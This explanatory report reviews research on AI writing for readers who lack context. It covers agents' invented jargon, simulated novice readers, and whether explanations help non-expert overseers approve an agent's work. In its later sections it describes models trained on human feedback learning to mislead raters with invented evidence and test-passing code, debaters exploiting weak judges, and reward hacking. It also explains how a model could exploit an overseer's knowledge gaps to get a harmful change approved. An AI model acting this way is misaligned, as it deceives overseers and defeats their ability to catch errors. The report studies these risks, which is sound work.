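Evidence about invented labels such as "lock trio" comes mainly from developers and users. In its guide to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic warns that after long tasks the model can write in shorthand joined by arrows or refer to reasoning the user never saw, but doesn't say how often this happens. In a July 2026 complaint reproduced in mcp.directory's *Stop Claude from inventing jargon*, a user said that Claude "invents concepts without defining them" and builds them into plans.

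The labels may originate in the model's private reasoning. *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes Anthropic's report on the training of Fable 5, in which reviewers found invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis in the model's reasoning. This happened during long runs in a few training environments, and the model usually returned to ordinary language before replying to a person. A label in a final report may therefore be jargon from the reasoning that the model failed to translate.

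Several agents working together could make the problem worse. According to Blockchain.News' *Claude agents develop dialect in long tasks* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, observed that the agents' jargon becomes more specialised as they repeat it to one another. This is one person's observation, and it doesn't show how well people understand the resulting reports.

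A model can also let its working show in text that uses only ordinary words. slhck.info (2026) describes a document that Claude revised by adding arguments against points its readers had never been told about. Claude had the earlier material in its context and wrote as if the readers did too. The manager's agent would make the same mistake if it told Priya that "the original plan for the exceptions was wrong" when she had never seen a plan.

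Some of the unfamiliar vocabulary, such as "load-bearing" and "gated on", comes from existing technical fields, as computer scientist Yuntian Deng points out in an interview for the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*. Claude can draw on the terms of many professions at once, and no single reader is likely to know them all. As with "net 60", a model would still know these terms in a new chat.

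### Writing for someone who was not there

Anthropic's suggested instructions for Fable 5 deal with both missing background and dense wording. They allow shorthand while the model works but tell it to write the final summary for someone who saw none of that work. It should give the outcome first, explain what it needs from the reader, and drop any labels it made up. To keep the summary short, it should leave out details that don't affect what the reader will do next, and not squeeze everything into fragments. An agent that followed this advice might write:

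> I have moved 37 of the 40 Heron customers to the new terms. I left out the three whose contracts don't allow it. Before I can finish, I need to check some invoices that have the wrong date.

This version is more than twice as long, but the manager can act on it without asking what anything means.

How much background a model leaves out and how densely it writes can change independently. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 as using little unexplained jargon but sometimes writing more densely than Fable 5, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks. It recommends telling the model to avoid "mannered prose", for example by writing "a parameter worth varying" instead of "a dial worth turning". Anthropic gives no figures for how well either set of instructions works.

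The manager could find out which problem a report has by showing it to one colleague who followed the work and one who did not. If only the second gets lost, the report probably leaves out background. If both do, the wording is probably unclear. The comparison with translated text can't reveal missing background, because a translation leaves out the same facts as the original.

A fresh instance could catch "lock trio", but it is less likely to notice that "Invoice date mismatch check still gates cutover" is hard to read. A model can refer back to every word of its input, while a person has to remember the start of a sentence until the end, so a sentence that tires the manager may be easy for the fresh instance.

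## How can a better simulated reader be built?

A fresh instance can look back at the whole text and draw on its training, and it tends to give an answer even when a newcomer would have none. In *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) built a simulated reader meant to reduce all three differences and compared it with real readers.

### A reader that loses the text

Soós and colleagues wanted to estimate how much people learn from science news without recruiting readers for every article. Their simulated reader answers the same six questions about a piece of research before and after reading about it. Two of the questions are true or false, four have several options, and all six include "I do not know" as an answer. The simulation has four steps:

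1. The model receives one of five role prompts. One describes a student who says "I do not know" unless the answer is obvious, and another describes a student who guesses quickly from familiar words.
2. Before reading, the model judges whether this student would be familiar with the subject of each question. If not, the answer is "I do not know". Otherwise, the model gives a probability for each possible answer, and a program draws one at random using those probabilities.
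3. The model reads the article and writes two short versions of what the student might remember. The program keeps one of them.
4. The model answers the questions again from that memory alone, and the program again draws from its probabilities.

The random draws stop the simulated readers from all giving the same answer. Suppose the model predicts that 50% of readers would choose one option, 30% would choose another and 20% would say "I do not know". With random draws, about 50 of 100 simulated readers would choose the first option, whereas all 100 would choose it if the model had to name the most likely answer each time.

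The knowledge gain is the difference between the two sets of answers:

> knowledge gain = share correct after reading − share correct before reading

People who already know most of the answers have little room to improve, so Soós and colleagues also calculate a normalised gain:

> normalised gain = knowledge gain ÷ (1 − share correct before reading)

Suppose newcomers answer 20% of the questions about Heron correctly before reading an email and 80% afterwards. The gain is 0.6 and the normalised gain is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so they learned three quarters of what they did not know. If another group starts at 60% and also reaches 80%, its gain is 0.2 and its normalised gain is 0.5.

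Thirty science and technology undergraduates took the same kind of test. Each read news articles on ten topics, research abstracts on another ten and X posts on another ten. Their average gain was 59 percentage points from the news articles, 54 from the abstracts and 27 from the posts. The difference between news articles and abstracts could be due to chance, but the students clearly learned less from the posts.

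### Which parts of the simulator matter

Soós and colleagues used these students' answers to set up the simulator. They sorted the students into the five types in the role prompts and simulated each type in the same proportion. They then adjusted the simulator, which runs on GPT-4o-mini, to bring its mix of correct, wrong and "I do not know" answers close to the students'. To find out which parts mattered, they started with the model answering directly and added one part at a time. These are the percentages of each kind of answer:

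| | Correct | Wrong | "I do not know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 35.2 | 40.7 | 24.1 |
| Model answering directly | 91.6 | 8.4 | 0 |
| + role prompts | 90.2 | 9.8 | 0 |
| + answering from memory | 77.6 | 22.4 | 0 |
| + "I do not know" option | 52.9 | 8.5 | 38.6 |
| + probabilities | 38.2 | 31.0 | 30.8 |

The role prompts hardly changed anything. Answering from memory helped somewhat, but the model still got more than twice as many questions right as the students did. Adding "I do not know" as an answer greatly reduced the share of correct answers, but it also left too few wrong ones. Only using the probabilities brought the wrong answers back. Wrong answers matter to a writer because they reveal misunderstandings that readers haven't noticed. The order of the steps may affect these results, since nobody tested the later steps without the earlier ones.

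To measure the overall mismatch, Soós and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

> mismatch = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the share of students who gave a kind of answer, q is the simulator's share, and Σ adds the results for the three kinds of answer. A perfect match scores 0. The mismatch was 4.95 for the model answering directly and 0.023 for the last version in the table. These scores make the improvement look larger than it is, because p ÷ q becomes very large when q is close to zero. Nearly all of the 4.95 comes from the missing "I do not know" answers.

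The last version's simulated readers got about as many questions wrong as the students did, but often not the same ones. On individual questions, their share of correct answers was off by 33 percentage points on average, and their knowledge gains had a correlation of only 0.26 with the students'. The comparison used the same students whose answers had shaped the simulator, so the simulator may fit other people less well.

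The complete simulator still answered too many questions correctly before reading. Its share of correct answers was off by 15 points at that stage, compared with 10 after a news article and 6 after an abstract. Before reading, there is no text to take away, so the simulator has to rely on the model's own estimate of what a student would find familiar.

Trained knowledge could also get into the memory. After reading "Everyone else goes to net 60", a model might write in its notes that the other customers have sixty days to pay. It would then use those notes to answer the payment question correctly, although Priya would not have understood the phrase.

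### Children who remember four facts

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026), a much larger study, tested the effect of limiting a model's memory. It used about 72,000 answers that 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 gave to reading questions. The pupils answered 69% of the questions correctly, while six models told to answer like a typical fifth-grader scored between 96% and 98.5%.

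Balog and Bakken had each model write down at most four facts from the text, then answer without seeing it again. This reduced the gap between simulated and real average scores from 27–30 percentage points to 3–13. In tests with two of the models, keeping random facts worked about as well as letting the model choose the important ones. Limiting the model's information therefore seems to matter more than how the facts are selected.

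The questions that were hard for the models still poorly matched those that were hard for the pupils. With the four-fact memory, the correlation between simulated and real difficulty was 0.22 to 0.38, compared with 0.90 between two separate groups of real pupils. Even random guessing scored 0.41, probably because true-or-false questions are easier to guess than questions with several boxes to tick. When the models saw each question before choosing two facts to keep, the correlation rose to as much as 0.46, but they again answered far too many questions correctly.

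Limiting a simulated reader's memory can therefore make it fail about as often as a real reader without showing which sentence needs fixing. Balog and Bakken acknowledge that their models still use general knowledge of language when answering, so the method would not remove a model's knowledge of what "net 60" means.

### Did it help real readers?

Soós and colleagues used their simulator to train the small model Qwen3-4B to write science news. They trained it only on articles from which the simulated readers had learned something. People recruited online then read its articles on 20 topics, along with articles by the same model without this training, which drafted and then revised each one.

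| | Trained writer | Untrained writer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct before reading | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Correct after reading | 88.1% | 85.5% |
| Knowledge gain (points) | 45.7 | 44.6 |
| Normalised gain | 0.777 | 0.719 |

The differences in correct answers after reading and in normalised gain were only narrowly statistically significant, and the difference in plain knowledge gain was not significant. In direct comparisons, people preferred the trained writer's article 87% of the time, a much clearer result than the small difference in what they learned.

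The experiment also can't show that the simulator was responsible. The untrained writer had no examples to learn from, so training on any good articles might have helped as much. Soós and colleagues compared training on selected articles with training on all of them, but they tested the results only on simulated readers. They found that the simulator predicted gains on individual topics poorly, and they recommend it for filtering drafts, not for replacing real readers.

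Asking a model to rate the articles would not have been a good substitute. Clarity ratings by Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlated at only 0.09 with people's normalised gains.

### Removing the knowledge

Unlearning deals with trained knowledge more directly, by retraining a model to lose or suppress something it learned. Song, Guo and Lin (2026) tried this in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, using Mistral-7B, a small open model, and 2,074 multiple-choice questions about Python programming. They trained the model towards plausible wrong answers on some questions while training it to keep its answers to others. They then tested it on different questions about the concepts it was meant to forget.

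The original model answered about 85% of the test questions correctly. Accuracy fell to about 75% when the researchers used 10% of the questions on the target concepts for unlearning, and to below 50% when they used 40% or more. Some of the new errors sounded like a beginner's. For example, the model claimed that a command for linking two error messages hides one of them for security.

Song and colleagues repeated the training with five different random starting points and got similar results. This shows that the method reliably lowers accuracy, but not that the model would stay ignorant throughout a long conversation. The model may also have learned to pick wrong answers without losing the knowledge behind the right ones. Further training on the forgotten questions restored some of its accuracy, which could happen whether the model had lost that knowledge or kept it.

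Song and colleagues say in their abstract that unlearning produced more novice-like answers than role prompts did. However, they compared the altered model only with the original and left the comparison with role prompts to future work. They also did not compare the altered model's mistakes with those of real beginners.

### Deciding what the person would know

Kang and colleagues propose leaving the knowledge in the model and having a second model supervise its replies. The second model would estimate the probability that a person with a given background knows a fact, and would accept that proportion of the replies that use it. If it estimated that 30% of customer support workers understand "net 60", it would accept about 30 out of 100 replies that rely on the term's correct meaning. The first model would have to redo the rest without using that meaning.

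No results exist for this proposal. The second attempt would depend on an instruction to ignore something, and such instructions often fail. The supervisor would also have to judge what people know, and models tend to underestimate what people find hard.

Kang and colleagues tested a simpler arrangement in which the supervisor only chooses among several replies from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to be an assistant. This produced more humanlike conversations, but the tests did not cover what the simulated person knew.

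One of their examples shows why assistant training can be a problem. In a travel-planning conversation, the person asking for help had a private list of preferences. When the other speaker asked how they were, a real person and a pretrained model in this role both said they were fine, but a model trained as an assistant immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. An assistant model playing Priya might be just as quick to mention anything in its prompt.

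In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should specify in advance what a simulated learner knows, what mistakes it makes and how both change with teaching. They rate such specifications from E0, where the designer specifies nothing, to E4, where records of real learners determine the details. They have not tested whether a specification makes simulations more accurate. A specification would at least make it easier to notice when a simulated reader uses knowledge it shouldn't have, for example if a simulated Priya mentions sixty days when she isn't supposed to know what "net 60" means.

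Woo, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Adaptive Personalization of Educational Readings with Simulated Learners*, went further and took the language model out of the answering step. Their program stores a learner's knowledge, misconceptions and memories of a text as numbers. A formula then scores the learner's chance of answering correctly. Its main terms are:

> score = 2.2 × knowledge − 1.25 × misconception + 0.38 × memory of the text − difficulty

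Smaller terms account for attention and guessing. Suppose Priya's knowledge of "net 60" is 0 and her belief that it means a discount has strength 0.8. The first two terms then sum to −1. For an accountant with full knowledge and no misconception, they sum to 2.2.

No language model chooses the simulated learner's answers, so a model's knowledge can't leak in at that step. But Woo and colleagues chose the weights by hand rather than fitting them to people's answers. The program also treats shorter sentences as clearer, a weakness it shares with the Flesch-Kincaid formula.

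### Smaller and older models

A smaller model makes more mistakes without being designed to. In Balog and Bakken's tests, GPT-4o-mini with a four-fact memory came within 10 points of the pupils' average score, while the more capable GPT-5.4 came within 13. The simulated classrooms of Acquaye and colleagues showed a similar pattern. However, Xiong and colleagues point out that a model can be too weak, so that it no longer makes its mistakes on the questions people find hard. A small model might know "net 60" and still misread a sentence that Priya would follow easily.

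Another option is a model trained only on older text. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 to check whether their model with a 1913 cutoff had learned anything from after that date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which covers similar models for Polish, lists others with much later cutoffs, including a series with one model for every year from 1999 to 2024. One of these might stand in for a reader who has never heard of a recent product. But Priya's knowledge doesn't stop at a date. Businesses were using "net 60" long before 1999, so even the 1999 model could have learned the term.

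The approaches differ in what knowledge they deal with and what they cost:

| Approach | Context knowledge | Trained knowledge | Main costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory, "I do not know" and probabilities | Limits what the reader keeps from the text | Reduces its effect | Several model calls per reader, and a study of real readers to set it up |
| Unlearning | No effect | Suppresses chosen topics | An open model, hundreds of example questions and new training for each topic |
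| Supervising model | Could block it | Could block it | Two models and repeated replies |
| Specified knowledge with a formula for answers | Blocks it | Blocks it | A list of everything relevant that the reader knows or misunderstands |
| Smaller model | No effect | Has less of it, but not the reader's particular gaps | Little to run, but choosing one requires data from real readers |
| Model trained on older text | No effect | Lacks anything after the cutoff | Training a new model, on 54 billion word fragments in the case of the 1913 model |

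A list of what a reader knows can become very long. Woo and colleagues needed 131 to 177 items for each of three introductory courses.

### A procedure for the manager's email

None of these systems is worth building for one email, and filtering the input is still the simplest way to deal with the notes about Heron. The manager can combine that with parts of the other methods:

1. Write five to ten questions that Priya must be able to answer to do the work, along with the right answers. The chat that contains the notes can help with this. The questions should come from the work and not from the email, because questions based on the email can't reveal what it leaves out. *Not tested.*
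2. Open a new chat and ask any questions that could be answered without the email, such as how long a "net 60" customer has to pay. If the model gets one right, its answer after reading will not show whether the email explains the point. *Tested only with science news, as part of the simulator by Soós and colleagues.*
3. Open another new chat and paste in the email, plus anything else Priya has seen. Ask the model to answer from this text alone, quote the words that support each answer, and say "I do not know" if the text doesn't settle it. *Partly tested.* Song tested fresh sessions on finding planted errors, with mixed results, but not on answering questions like these.
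4. Ask for a list of every name, abbreviation and specialised phrase that the email doesn't define. The model shouldn't try to guess which ones Priya knows. *Partly tested.* *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) sets models the related task of deciding whether a given term is one that a layperson is unlikely to understand, but the models don't have to find the terms themselves.
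5. Revise the email, then give it to two or three people who joined recently and ask them the same questions. *Tested as a way of measuring understanding, though not with emails like this one.*

No study has tested the whole procedure. The first and third steps resemble the routine Mintlify describes, in which a document is ready once a fresh instance answers the questions consistently and finds no new gaps. The manager's email could meet that standard with "net 60" still unexplained. The second and fourth steps are meant to catch such terms.

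A few real readers are enough to find common misunderstandings, but not rare ones. If a share p of newcomers would misread a sentence, the chance that at least one of n readers does so is:

> chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With three readers, the chance is 88% if half of all newcomers would misread it, but only 27% if one in ten would.

Researchers have often skipped this kind of check. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) cites a review of work on simulated learners from 2010 to 2019, in which almost half the studies reported no formal validation.

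After the first four steps, the manager might send this version to the test readers:

> Hi Priya, could you take over the Heron accounts from Thursday? These are forty customers we're moving off our old billing system. Please don't change the payment terms for Abbott, Lindqvist or Marsh, because their contracts don't allow it. Everyone else should get sixty days to pay each invoice.

One of them might still ask whether the sixty days apply to invoices customers have already received. If the manager hadn't thought of that question, the fresh instance and the list of terms probably wouldn't have revealed it.

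## Do AI explanations help non-experts judge an AI's work?

Priya can ask a colleague about anything in the manager's email that puzzles her. Someone who has to approve an AI agent's work may have only the agent's own explanation. Suppose an agent maintains the patient records at a small clinic, and the clinic's administrator must approve or reject each change it proposes. One morning it sends her this:

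> I found 212 pairs of duplicate patient records and would like to merge them. The two records in each pair have the same name, date of birth and address. Where they differ, the system will keep the newer entry. Patients will stop getting every reminder twice.

The administrator understands every sentence of the explanation, and all of it is true. But she handles appointments and billing, and she doesn't know that the system stores a patient's allergies as a single entry, so "keep the newer entry" sounds to her like keeping the latest phone number. If an older record lists a penicillin allergy and the newer one has "none known", the merge will erase the allergy.

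Given the same explanation, she would approve this change whether or not the system safely combined the two allergy lists. Her approval is a formality because it doesn't depend on the one fact that determines whether the merge is safe.

A simple way to measure what an overseer (a person responsible for checking, approving or correcting what an AI system does) contributes is to compare two rates:

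> discrimination = % of sound proposals approved − % of faulty proposals approved

An administrator who approves 95% of sound changes and 95% of faulty ones scores 0, the same as if she had tossed a coin. One who approves every sound change and rejects every faulty one scores 100.

### Feeling informed, understanding and deciding correctly

The agent's message had three effects on the administrator that are easy to confuse:

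| Outcome | How researchers can measure it | Did it happen? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She feels informed | Ratings of clarity, trust or confidence | Yes |
| She understands the explanation | Questions about what it says | Yes |
| She decides correctly | Comparison with the right decision | No |

Many studies measure only people's impressions, such as how well they think they understand an AI's work. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), model-written explanations of charts about an AI's output raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. Their trust also rose by 0.26 points, apparently because they felt they understood more, but that is an improvement only if the AI is trustworthy.

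*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI system after reading its explanations but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

Better understanding may not change decisions either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Martens and colleagues in which a language model explained another AI's predictions as short stories. The stories greatly improved people's understanding of how the AI reached its predictions but had no effect on whether people agreed with those predictions.

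Laypeople may also miss differences that matter to a specialist. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated the answers ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three models about equally well. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete.

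### Answers that people cannot check

To find out whether explanations improve decisions, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most of the problems were too hard for them to solve. Each person saw eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. The study had five groups of 25, which saw different things alongside the answer. The first two columns show the percentage of answers each group accepted:

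| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
| An argument for it | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and displayed reasoning persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures only partly support this. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 4, so people's judgement improved slightly. But even in the best groups, people accepted about half of the wrong answers. Showing both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, although the seven-point difference could easily be chance in groups this small.

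The explanations people rated most helpful were not the ones that helped them most. They called the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning only 56.5%. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't. They gave these ratings after judging the answer, so some may have called the reasoning helpful because they already believed the answer.

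More time and access to the internet may not solve the problem. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) hired 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions each. The questions covered surgery, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and they spent about 20 minutes researching each question online.

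The freelancers ended up with the right answer 73% to 74% of the time. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so accepting every answer unread would have worked just as well. They also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Half of the freelancers had received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up, but these didn't improve their accuracy.

Explanations can also make people follow an AI more often without making them more accurate. Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. None of the explanations changed accuracy. People who saw neutral explanations followed the prediction more often than people who saw the prediction alone, and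 much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. They did so even though they learned after every choice whether they had been right.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations helped people use an AI's advice slightly better overall. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with an explanation (37.7%) as without one (40.0%).

### When an explanation gives people something to check

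*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of explanations. In one experiment, 80 people each answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with suggestions from ChatGPT-5. By design, six of the ten suggestions were right. People who saw only the suggestions got 48.5% of the questions right, while those who also saw ChatGPT's explanations got 72.5%, more than the model's own 60%. When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw explanations found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who didn't.

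The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles. Twenty-seven people solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose when they saw the explanation, though it had hardly changed when they saw the answer.

One possible reason is that readers can compare each step of a verbal argument with the wording of an LSAT question, which is harder to do with a pattern of shapes. The explanations also came from different AI systems, so their quality may have differed. Either way, the clinic administrator is worse off than the LSAT group, because she doesn't have the fact she needs in front of her.

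An AI can supply missing facts without giving a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this by asking people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. It focused on 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. The fact-checker judged 60.5% of these correctly, while people working without it judged 69.3% correctly.

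Accuracy rose to 73.3% when people saw the fact-checker's search results and quotations from the web, but not its reasoning or verdict. This evidence helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did no better overall than people without help. They improved more than with the evidence alone when the fact-checker was right, but were less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong.

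The evidence also stopped helping once people had practice. In a later round, they were more accurate on their own, and showing them the reasoning, verdict and confidence score now made them worse overall. A display that suits an administrator in her first month may therefore not suit her a year later.

Evidence can also make a wrong verdict more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that help from a language model raised 46 physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician rejected the model's answer 92% of the time if it had no citation and only 35% of the time if it had one. These physicians knew far more about medicine than the administrator knows about databases.

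### Approving an agent's work

An agent's mistake may lie in any of dozens of steps, and the person reviewing its work often sees only a summary. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied this problem with an agent that uses a web browser. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent several tasks. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though the participants could inspect the agent's steps and screenshots.

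The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a study, 12 participants found errors faster with this display, but their final decisions were hardly more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they had been with the old display. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

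These studies are small, but they identify a problem that clearer writing alone can't fix. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an approver has to assess each decision as an expert in the task would. The agent may also have made important choices that it never mentions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of how well monitoring systems find such choices, including assumptions an agent makes when its instructions are incomplete. Treating an allergy list like a phone number is one such assumption.

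People may notice more errors when they take part in the work than when they review it afterwards. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 people used an agent that let them inspect and change each step, and they caught errors that a review of the finished work would have missed. At the clinic, the agent could show the administrator one pair of records before and after merging. She might then notice the missing allergy without knowing how the system stores allergies.

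### Training models to win approval

Training can make wrong answers more convincing. Developers often train models on human feedback, where people rate answers and the model learns to give more answers like the highly rated ones. If the raters can't tell wrong answers from right ones, this training rewards answers that merely look right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can lead a model to mislead people without anyone intending it. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The first model's reward was based on human ratings, while the second was rewarded for passing two simple tests that imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes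 to judge each program.

The training made people more likely to approve the models' work but hardly made it more correct. These are the percentages of wrong outputs that people approved:

| Task | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward based on ratings for this task | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, reward based on general chat ratings | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs | 29.6 | 47.9 |

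After training, the question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models misled people much less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem.

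The models date from 2023 and people had little time, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current models mislead people. But later work supports the general concern. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites several recent studies in which people found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong.

Researchers have also looked for training methods that avoid the problem, such as debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises two recent studies. In one, training with debate made models more accurate at mathematics, but they also learned to exploit the weaker model that judged them. The other, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), provided the first evidence that debate training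 makes models less likely to earn high scores without doing the task properly, compared with ordinary training on another model's feedback.

### Can a debate help a non-expert judge?

In principle, debate suits someone like the administrator, because pointing out what the first model left out helps the opposing model make its case. Carro and colleagues tested debate in experiments with 507 people. In one group, people chose between two statements about a little-known area of science or technology, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, people questioned a single model that argued for one of the statements, which was equally likely to be right or wrong. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

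The improvement after debate is weaker evidence that debate helps than it looks. The researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, and the debate group began below 50%, the score expected from guessing. People who picked at random after the debate would therefore also have improved. The two groups' final scores differ by nine points, which could be chance with groups of this size. However, people who were confident after a debate were more often right. In the pooled experiments, those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone who had read a debate. A majority vote among several judges also gave better results than a single judge.

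Simulated judges did not reliably respond like people. When a prompt gave Claude Sonnet 4 a mistaken belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after the debate. Most of the other proprietary models improved, but a developer who tested only Claude Sonnet 4 might have concluded that debate makes judges less accurate.

Other studies of debate have found limited benefits. Jain and colleagues showed people two complete fact-checks that argued for opposite verdicts, which was no better than giving them no help. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people talked to an older OpenAI model about specialist questions, and half first read its arguments for both answers. That half was no more accurate overall but did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

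According to Carro and colleagues, debate worked best in earlier experiments when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. The clinic's situation is similar because a second model could look inside the records system. That model would help the administrator only if it identified what would happen to the allergies and explained it in terms she understood. A debate about whether the records are duplicates would not inform her about the danger.

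### Filling a gap or exploiting it

To warn the administrator about the allergies, the agent needs to recognize that she doesn't know how the system stores them. Otherwise, it may not explain this, just as the manager didn't explain what Heron was. Better predictions of what readers know would therefore make honest explanations more useful.

The same ability could help a model get a harmful change approved. "Keep the newer entry" reassures the administrator only because she doesn't know about the allergy list. A model that can predict her reaction could choose that wording over an equally true description that would worry her.

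Some evidence suggests that models could use such an advantage. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones. They also cite several studies in which tailoring a message to its reader made it more persuasive, and one in which tailoring political messages didn't.

The debate experiments don't show how far a model could exploit gaps in a real overseer's knowledge. Carro and colleagues did not tell the debaters what the judges believed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), some debaters knew the judge's background, but only when the judge was another model.

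How a model uses its knowledge of a reader probably depends on what its training rewards. A model rewarded for an overseer's approval can get it by explaining what the overseer doesn't know or by taking advantage of that ignorance. If training instead rewards the overseer's correct decisions, the model gets no reward for misleading the overseer into approving a harmful change. But developers can only give that reward when they know the right decision, and people most need help when the right answer is hard to establish.

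A model that knows less about its readers is not a safe alternative. An agent that didn't know what the administrator knew could write the same message by accident, and the patient would still lose the allergy record. The administrator couldn't tell from the message whether the omission was accidental.

The administrator could question the agent further, but the answers would help only if they could reveal the problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses such conversations using two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person does the check incorrectly. Suppose these are at most 20% and 10% for each check, whatever happened in the earlier ones. A false claim then passes one check at most 30% of the time, and three checks at most 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. But if the administrator doesn't know that the merge affects allergies, she may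 ask all three questions about whether the records are duplicates, and the agent could answer them all truthfully.

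## How can an explanation for a non-expert overseer be tested?

The clinic's administrator couldn't tell from the agent's message that the merge would erase recorded allergies. A developer could have found this out beforehand by showing the message and two conflicting patient records to someone like her and asking what the merged record would contain. If that person expected the merged record to keep the penicillin allergy, the explanation would have failed the test.

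Researchers have built several tests of whether a recipient can use an explanation. The recipient gets no other account of how the system works and must use the explanation for a task, such as predicting the system's behaviour or spotting a mistake. An explanation that only sounds clear gets no credit. In most of these tests the recipient is a language model, which costs less than a person but may have information the overseer lacks.

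### Predicting the activity of a neuron

Some explanations describe a small part of a model. A neuron is one of the many units inside a model, and its activation is a number that shows how strongly it responds to each piece of input. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a method for explaining neurons automatically, which *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes:

1. GPT-4 reads five excerpts of text that strongly activate a neuron and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
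2. GPT-4 then receives only this explanation and predicts the neuron's activations on new text.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is the explanation's score.

An incomplete explanation can still get a high score. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which applies the method to image recognition, describes a neuron that responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. Suppose its activations for pictures of a ski slope, a terrier, a kettle and a chair are 8, 4, 0 and 0. Someone who knows only that it responds to snow might predict 8, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.87, although the explanation leaves out the dogs.

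Bills and colleagues acknowledged that their explanations described when a neuron was active, but not the mechanism behind it. Scores were lower for larger models, and many neurons responded to several unrelated things. In a check that required more compute, the researchers replaced a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's output changed.

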